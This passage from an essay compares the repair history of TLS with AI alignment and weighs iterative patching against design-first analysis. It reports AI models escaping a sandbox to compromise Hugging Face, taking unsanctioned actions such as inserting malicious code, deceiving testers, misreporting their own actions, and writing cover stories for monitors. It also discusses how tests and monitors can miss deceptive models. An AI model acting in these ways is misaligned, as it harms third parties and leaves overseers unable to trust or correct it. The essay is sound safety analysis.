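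Yudkowsky also wants developers to avoid creating a hostile AI, but thinks this is much harder than Shah does. They therefore disagree more about how likely developers are to create an adversary by accident than about whether security matters. Security engineers' habits would still be useful to someone who thought such an accident unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

### Patches, layers and proofs

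A computer security specialist who writes as elspood argues that alignment can't rely on patching, but that patching taught the software industry a good deal. In *Security Mindset*, elspood (2022) describes testing one organisation's website every year and finding the same fault in the same form. The site displayed text from visitors without checking it for code, so an attacker could make other visitors' browsers run a malicious program, which is called cross-site scripting. Each year the organisation added a filter for the latest attack, and the next year elspood found another attack that worked.

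For example, a filter might remove the word `script`:

```
Attack:          <script>steal()</script>
After filter:    blocked
Next attack:     <img src=x onerror=steal()>
After filter:    the browser runs steal()
```

The proper repair is to encode the text before displaying it. If the site replaces every `<` with `&lt;`, the browser shows the symbol on the page and runs neither attack, so the site no longer has to predict what attackers will write.

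Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled*, see the same pattern in the extra training companies use to stop language models from giving harmful answers. Someone finds a way round the restrictions and the company trains the model to resist that trick, but many similar ones may still work. The paper calls for a more principled approach that draws on lessons from cybersecurity.

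So far this supports the case against patching. But elspood also admits that the industry had to see a great many attacks before people understood what the right repair for cross-site scripting looked like. Keeping a list of bad examples may be what eventually leads somebody to the general solution. The full argument is therefore:

1. Engineers often need many real examples of a failure before they understand its cause.
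2. Advanced AI may not allow many examples, because the first serious one could kill everyone.
3. Developers will therefore have to imagine failures that engineers in other fields could observe.

This is a better argument than saying that patches don't work, and it fits TLS well. Repeated attacks on CBC padding did little to reveal the right order of encryption and authentication, which Krawczyk had already recommended in 2001. But researchers did learn from attacks such as the Triple Handshake what their models lacked. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which elspood says rests largely on intuition from twenty years of watching software fail.

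Barak accepts much of the pessimism about quick solutions but is more hopeful in his conclusion. He recommends defence in depth, with several protections during training and use, so that one can catch what another misses. He doesn't expect a single insight to make AI safe. Developers also have to build the means of repair in advance. A better way to find software flaws would be of little use without a system for distributing signed updates. Barak points out that researchers knew of weaknesses in the hash function MD5 in 1996, but many systems still used it as late as 2020.

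He also considers detection more important than prevention. If an AI only refuses dangerous requests, a person can keep trying until one works, but if the company investigates suspicious requests, every attempt risks getting that person caught. The TLS equivalent is public certificate logs, which make false certificates like DigiNotar's easier to spot.

Yudkowsky is less impressed by layers. In his example, somebody who doesn't understand cryptography encrypts a message with twenty home-made ciphers in a row, and an NSA intern could break the result in an afternoon. He doesn't object to extra protection, but he wants at least one defence that should work by itself. The hybrid key exchange in TLS meets this standard, since cryptographers had good reason to trust each half alone. It is therefore evidence for adding layers only when each is strong and they are unlikely to fail together.

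In elspood's view, complete proofs of software are out of reach, even though proof would be the obvious way to get a defence that works by itself. No program can decide for every other program whether it will stop, and this rules out a universal checker for many other properties too. A commenter on the section *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* replied that engineers only need to check the program they build, and that they can design it to be easy to check. The commenter expected this to be easier than many other parts of alignment.

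The commenter has the stronger argument about TLS, since the TLS 1.3 working group changed its design partly so that researchers could prove things about it. But elspood and the commenter agreed that somebody must first define the desired properties formally. "Only the client and server know the key" is much easier to define than "the AI does what people want".

### One critical try

Yudkowsky popularised the phrase "first critical try" in 2022 and gives his fullest recent account of the idea in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026). ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Yudkowsky's main examples come from space and war, and his case for the view does not depend on any comparison with security.

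NASA's Viking 1 probe had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Its designers had expected it to need repairs, so they had made it possible to update the software by radio. In November 1982, engineers on Earth sent an update to protect the battery, but it overwrote the program that pointed the antenna. The probe could no longer receive updates, so they could not undo the mistake. Remote updates had helped, but they were not equivalent to having physical access to the probe.

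The Mars Observer, launched in 1992, failed three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapour had leaked during eleven months in zero gravity and then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes and understood the physics well, but no test on Earth fully reproduced those eleven months.

The argument about AI can be put as follows:

1. Some future AI will be powerful enough that a serious failure would leave nobody able to correct it.
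2. Developers can experiment safely only on AIs that do not have this power.
3. An AI that could take control may behave differently from one that couldn't, if only because it would have more to gain by trying.

So the first time people face a dangerous system, they will have to rely on lessons from safer ones. Yudkowsky says he isn't claiming that they can learn nothing beforehand, or that an AI would become powerful overnight. France, for example, learned plenty from the First World War and built the Maginot Line accordingly, but Germany attacked through the Ardennes in 1940 and defeated France before it could rebuild its defences.

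Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Steven Adler's review, they compare controlling a superintelligence to the most difficult kind of space mission and consider it harder still. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, says the book's argument still works if AI improves fairly slowly.

Barak (2025) disagrees in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, saying that the book draws too sharp a line between the time before a dangerous AI exists and the time after. AI has improved quickly but continuously, and companies use each generation for longer and more important tasks than the last. If a tendency to hide misaligned aims grows from one generation to the next, it should cause visible accidents long before an AI can kill everyone. People will also have better AI to help with defence and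 research. Barak accepts that people might explain the warnings away, but they would then have missed many chances to respond.

Someone who appears to be Yudkowsky replied that this misses the point, because people can learn from a failure before the line, but a failure after it kills them. Crossing the line gradually doesn't guarantee that the earlier lessons will still apply.

Another commenter on Barak's review accepted this distinction but doubted that it settled much. The commenter argued that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions need not matter, and someone has to show that this particular change is likely to make safety methods fail. A commenter on *Irretrievability* likewise thought the real question was how much people would learn compared with how much they needed to know. This seems right, though neither side has good estimates of those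 two amounts.

The most worrying possibility for Barak's view is that developers stop seeing warning signs before AI becomes dangerous. Suppose AI capability runs from 1 to 10. From level 5 an AI can reliably hide its real aims, and from level 9 it can take control. Developers can catch and study deceptive AIs below level 5. From level 5 to level 8, every AI looks well behaved, whether or not developers have fixed the problem.

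Barak thinks this is very unlikely, because an AI would have to be perfect at hiding its intentions while still making mistakes at other tasks. It would also have to care so much about a later generation's success that it never acted for itself. One commenter asked whether he would change his mind if AIs did share the same aims and were willing to wait. Arguments from TLS can't settle whether AI systems are like that.

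### TLS as a case for iteration

Someone who favours the iterate-and-patch view can argue from TLS like this:

1. Nobody in the 1990s knew enough to design TLS 1.3.
2. Attacks on the software people were using revealed what experts had missed and persuaded everyone to give up weak options.
3. The designers used those lessons to build a protocol whose full handshake has had no published practical attack since 2018.

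Good evidence supports the first premise. Neither Wagner and Schneier nor Krawczyk foresaw the padding attack, and researchers had no workable definition of security for the handshake until 2012. If researchers had tried to design a provably secure protocol in 1995, they would probably have proved the wrong properties.

Waiting would also have done harm. Without SSL, people would have sent card numbers and passwords over the web unencrypted, or not used it for anything private. Even SSL 2.0 protected them from someone who was only listening, if it used a strong enough cipher and unpredictable keys. A flawed version that engineers later replaced was better than nearly twenty years without any protection.

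Formal analysis also partly supports the case for iteration, because researchers relied on earlier attacks to know what to analyse. Even after five earlier versions and many drafts, the designers of TLS 1.3 had to change it when trials showed that real networks blocked it, so it seems unlikely that anyone could have produced it on the first try.

The slow repairs weaken this argument less than they seem to. Much of the delay came from waiting for millions of separately owned machines to upgrade. A company that runs its own AI model can change it for all its customers at once, so it might learn and make repairs much faster than the TLS community did.

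### TLS as a case for designing first

The same history supports a different argument:

1. Every failure of TLS left people able to study the protocol and repair it.
2. Patching without changing the design often failed, sometimes for decades.
3. The lasting repairs removed whole constructions, and analysis caught serious flaws in the new design before anyone depended on it.

On this view, repeated exposure to attacks helped make TLS safe only because the world could withstand the failures while people found a better method. Nobody would recommend taking 14 to 19 years to ban a known weakness if it might cause a permanent failure.

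RSA padding is the clearest evidence for the second premise, because some libraries still got the countermeasure wrong after 25 years of feedback. The evidence for the third premise is TLS 1.3, whose designers removed RSA key exchange and fixed draft 10's client authentication flaw before it could harm any user.

Using TLS as a precedent also introduces survivorship bias. People can study its thirty-year history only because none of its early failures ended its development, and systems that survive long enough to have many versions will make iteration look safe. TLS's survival is therefore weak evidence about technologies with more dangerous failures, though this doesn't show that AI will be different.

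Designing for proof has its own limits. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, repeats a warning from 2016 that mathematics can't secure anything by itself. Someone has to turn it into software, run that software on real hardware and connect it to a network, and each step can introduce new weaknesses. Duong's post on BEAST quotes a similar point from Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA: "Cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated."

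Advocates of designing first therefore have to explain how AI developers would find the faults their models left out. Researchers found many such faults in TLS by attacking the same programs that banks and browsers used, in a laboratory. An attack that worked there would usually work outside too. Yudkowsky's central claim is that nobody can safely run the equivalent test on a superintelligence, because an AI that is safe to test lacks the power that makes a superintelligence dangerous.

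## Whether the conditions that made TLS repairable hold for AI

Engineers could keep repairing TLS because six conditions held. Researchers looked for faults and reported them, and everyone could recognise a break. The faulty software did not resist repair, and no failure was large enough to stop the people making repairs. Engineers could replace the software in use, though often slowly. By the time of TLS 1.3, the protocol's goals were also precise enough for researchers to prove that the design met them. Unless the same conditions hold for AI, the TLS record is not a good reason to expect developers to fix AI's faults as they appear. A condition may also hold for the AI systems people use now but not for more powerful ones.

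Much of the recent evidence comes from an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the company was testing the models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

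### Who finds the faults

Outside researchers found most of the flaws in TLS, and anyone with a copy of OpenSSL could look for them. Outsiders find faults in AI too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during tests of their hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

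AI companies also report their own incidents. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's, and by August every major AI lab had reported a recent cyber incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Netscape was less open in 1995, when two students had to decompile its browser to learn how it generated random numbers.

But outsiders can study only the models they can reach. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The public knows about these models only through the companies and anonymous sources, more than two dozen of whom spoke to Mills. Some employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety. In 2011 a researcher could attack TLS 1.0 with a laptop and a browser, but studying the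 most powerful AI model requires its owner's permission.

A model's owner can also miss faults. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. People are fairly good at finding and reporting faults in released models, but the most dangerous faults will probably appear first in unreleased models, which far fewer people examine.

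### Recognising a failure

When Bleichenbacher's attack decrypted a session, nobody could dispute that the protection had failed. Some AI failures are just as clear, such as a model breaking into another company's servers. Others show up only in careful tests. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and carried on with tasks without asking for permission. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

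People who favour iterating and patching would say this is how the process should work. The tests found a fairly subtle fault, and the company withdrew the model before any customer relied on it, whereas nobody did anything comparable for SSL 2.0.

But how much a passed test shows depends on how often the test catches deceptive models. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Suppose developers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden aim. If their tests catch 90 per cent of such models and never fail a good one, a pass lowers that chance to about 2 per cent. If such models are good at recognising tests, the tests might catch only 10 per cent of them, and a pass would lower the chance only to about 18 per cent. The developers see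 the same result in both cases, and the catch rate that distinguishes them is hard to measure if the models are good at deceiving them.

One way around this is to rely less on what a model writes. OpenAI's monitoring now starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. This is promising because internal activity may be harder to disguise than explanations. But developers still have to check that the detectors work. A TLS researcher could check an attack by comparing a decrypted cookie with the real one. AI developers can do the same only when they have deliberately given a model a hidden aim, and a fault they planted may not resemble one that arises by itself.

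### Whether the system resists repair

OpenSSL had many bugs, but none stopped anyone from installing a patch. AI companies can still correct their models too. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face incident and paused some of its training for two weeks.

The models had nevertheless got past controls meant to isolate them. Forkast reports that Anthropic's Claude kept attacking during a cyber evaluation even after recognising that its target was real. These models were most likely pursuing their assigned tasks too persistently rather than trying to protect themselves. That is somewhat reassuring, but developers need to keep a faulty model contained while they repair it, whatever its reasons for getting out. A model that misreports its own actions also makes the fault harder to diagnose.

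OpenAI has since built a system for stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself fails.

The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to act. Under the monitoring rules it published in August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system raising a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the work unless they established within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A model could therefore run for an hour after the first sign of trouble even if everyone followed the rules, and much longer if the monitoring missed the problem.

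The best argument for optimism is that the off switch is outside the model. A model would have to get past the monitoring, the isolation and the switch, and engineers can strengthen all three without understanding its aims. But OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the defending models have the same fault as the one they are guarding, the company will depend on faulty systems to carry out the repair, which the engineers who fixed OpenSSL did not have to do.

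### How large the losses can be

A break in TLS could expose or alter only what people sent over TLS, and browser makers could still respond after the DigiNotar interception. The Hugging Face incident compromised only parts of two companies' systems, and OpenAI could still investigate it and tighten its controls.

Companies try to keep losses small by releasing models in stages. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced hacking features of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model it shelved, to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use, and public release, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage.

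Staged release reduces the harm from customers who misuse a model, but it does less to reduce the harm from a failure inside the company, where the Hugging Face incident began. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The possible losses also grow as models become more capable. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human help. Axios reports that Stanford researchers have used AI to create a synthetic virus. Neither has caused a disaster. But while browser makers could end the DigiNotar attack by withdrawing their trust in one company, nobody could recall a dangerous virus once it had spread.

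If losses grow gradually, moderate ones may frighten people into acting before one too large to survive. There is some evidence for this, because a breach of computer systems was enough to make OpenAI hold back its largest planned training run. But the moderate losses have to come first. The order didn't matter for TLS, because even its worst failure was small enough to survive.

### Replacing what is already in use

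Many public web servers still accept TLS 1.0 long after newer versions replaced it, but a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can replace the model for every customer within days.

AI alignment repairs may need to reach users faster than TLS repairs did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The IETF fixed TLS 1.0's predictable starting values in 2006, but hardly anyone had installed the fix when Duong and Rizzo demonstrated the BEAST attack five years later. At METR's estimated rate, AI time horizons would double about 17 times in five years (60 months ÷ 3.6).

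| Delay | Example | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | OpenAI's training pause after the Hugging Face incident | 0.13 | 9 per cent |
| 4 months | OpenSSL's first patch for Vaudenay's padding attack | 1.1 | 2 times |
| 8 months | POODLE to the ban on SSL 3.0 | 2.2 | 5 times |
| 5 years | TLS 1.1's fix to BEAST | 16.7 | About 100,000 times |

The last figure is not a forecast. METR's best result for a public model is about 27 hours, and 100,000 times that is roughly 300 years of continuous work, far longer than any task METR could test. The shorter delays are more informative. If developers took eight months to repair a fault, the newest models by then could handle tasks five times as long as the models the repair was made for.

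The calculation leaves out that the owner of a hosted model can deploy a fix without waiting for millions of other people to install it. A longer time horizon also doesn't necessarily mean greater danger, and more capable models can help with repairs.

The sum also leaves out downloaded models, for which the delay has no end. When OpenAI postponed the release of an openly accessible model, its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", Samaa TV reports. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Mistakes in models with public weights are therefore the hardest to correct, yet Forkast reports that the White House's AI framework excludes these models from federal security review.

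People could still protect whatever such a model might attack. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", in which defenders can use powerful AI to find and fix security flaws before the same abilities become widely available. Browser makers took a similar approach to Logjam by rejecting short primes. This approach would work less well for embedded devices that nobody can update, and not at all for a danger that has no patch.

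### A goal precise enough to prove

The specification of TLS 1.3 listed eight security goals, and researchers turned most of them into formulas they could prove. AI developers have nothing like this for a whole model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results). Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risk. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

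Nobody can yet write "this model does what people want" in a form that a proof checker could use, even though people and machines that can prove things are no longer scarce. Mills mentions that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. But mathematicians already had an exact statement of that hypothesis to work from.

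Developers could still prove narrower statements, including some that don't mention the model's aims. For example:

```
for every program P in the test environment, every time t,
and every machine M outside the environment:
    P cannot send data to M at time t
```

This property resembles the goals that researchers proved for TLS. Engineers could design a sandbox small and simple enough to prove that it has this property, and the proof would hold whether the model was hostile or friendly. Nick Szabo hoped for something similar when he argued that good enough security would make an AI's goals irrelevant.

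But the proof would cover only the sandbox, and people use a model to act on its answers, which have to leave the sandbox. A model could satisfy the formula and still give persuasive but harmful advice. Like the TLS proofs that missed the Selfie attack, the proof could also omit something that matters in practice, such as a hardware fault.

### Whether today's repairs tell us about the dangerous case

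AI developers have improved their models by iterating and patching, correcting many faults after discovering them. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised task. When a model designed for long tasks caused incidents inside the company, OpenAI paused its internal use, turned the incidents into new tests, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of judging each action alone.

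In each case people could still stop the model and change it. On the first-critical-try view, the failure to worry about is one that people can't repair because it takes away this ability, for instance if an AI gains control of the computers it runs on and copies itself elsewhere.

Successful repairs still give some evidence of whether companies notice problems and will accept delays to fix them, and of which training methods reduce deception. If the same methods kept working through many generations of models, that would be a reason to expect them to work on the next one.

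The record so far is mixed. GPT-6 Astra improved at staying within its task, but the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did badly at this. OpenAI strengthened containment in its research environments after the Hugging Face incident, but in September another research model gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection. This is a better kind of repair because it removes the connection instead of trying to control its use, much as TLS 1.3 removed RSA key exchange.

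A repair is also evidence only about the conditions in which it was tested. OpenSSL's 2001 patch worked against attackers who read its error messages, but not against those who timed them. Similarly, if developers train a model to stop deceiving them while it is still too weak to deceive them well, they learn little about a model that could hide its aims and would gain from doing so. Today's repairs are therefore reasonable evidence about slightly more capable models, but weak evidence about a model that could take control.

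Developers could strengthen the evidence by writing down, before they train a new model, how often they expect it to deceive its testers and why. If their predictions were right through several large increases in capability, they would have good reason to think they understood the cause of deception and not just its symptoms. OpenAI was expecting to release GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks when the model's tests went badly, so the company probably doesn't understand deception that well yet.

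### Iterating only where failure is recoverable

A natural compromise is to iterate where failure is recoverable and to require analysis in advance where it is not. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already applies a version of this. It requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model that reaches the "high" level of a dangerous capability. If a model reaches the "critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model.

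OpenAI had to apply this rule in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after internal tests, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. The company paused work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it says it restarted on 28 August after setting new requirements. The new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. This suggests that a company can follow the compromise, at least for a few weeks and when it can afford the added cost.

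However, the compromise depends on knowing beforehand which failures are recoverable, and people are often wrong about this. OpenAI ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident in an environment that it believed was isolated. Website operators likewise saw no danger in leaving SSL 2.0 switched on until the DROWN attack. Besides, OpenAI learned that GPT-6 Astra might be critical by testing it, so a possibly critical model existed before the strictest rules applied to it. It would be safer to treat a new model as critical until its developers have shown that it isn't. This would delay some harmless models, but developers can recover from a delay.

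Competition is another difficulty. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI said it might "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. This exception would weaken the requirements just when the pressure to break them is strongest. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August 2026, while OpenAI was pausing some of its training, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. By November Anthropic was telling Mills that it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. Altman had meanwhile raised with OpenAI's staff the idea of a joint voluntary pause, but Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) notes that agreement with rivals may be difficult. Browser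 makers and website operators were in a similar position with RC4, which neither side wanted to drop first, but the IETF could at least ban it for everyone.

OpenAI has proposed shared rules that would require AI developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model.

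OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help decide when a model has reached a threshold. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Developers could use perplexity to decide when a check is due, but it doesn't measure whether the model is safe. The proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold or what a developer must do to pass the check.

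It may also turn out that nobody can do the analysis. In that case, the compromise requires stopping at the threshold. Some of the people who spoke to Mills think companies should stop training new models now, because researchers have found no technical way to control the most advanced ones. Others think the problem is fixable. If companies went ahead on the best available analysis, however weak, they would be back to releasing first and patching later, in the one area where the compromise was meant to prevent that.

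### What could take the place of the proofs

Some of what TLS 1.3 had before its release has a partial counterpart in AI.

| What TLS 1.3 had | Nearest counterpart for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A list of exact security goals | Capability thresholds and limits on what a model may do | A definition of a safe model |
| An attacker with stated powers | Models that attack the company's own containment in tests | A limit on what a more capable model could do |
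| Machine-checked proofs | Safety cases, and possibly proofs about sandboxes | Proofs about the model itself |
| Independent teams studying each draft | Tests by bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute | Routine outside access to unreleased models |
| Checks against known attacks | Tests based on past incidents | Evidence about faults that nobody has seen |

The lack of outside access is the easiest gap to close. The TLS working group published its drafts, and several teams competed to find flaws in them. An AI company can't safely publish the weights of a dangerous model, but it could let outside researchers test the model on the company's computers before each new stage of training. The researchers would need enough time and the freedom to publish what they found.

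The attacker's abilities are much harder to bound for AI than they were for TLS. The TLS proofs allowed an attacker to control the whole network, but assumed that nobody could break good cryptography. To make a similar argument about a future AI, developers would have to set an upper bound on the abilities of a system they have not yet built. For now they can often avoid this by showing that a model is too weak to do irreversible harm, however bad its aims. Once a model is strong enough, they would have to rely on containment or on evidence about its aims, which they can't yet measure reliably.
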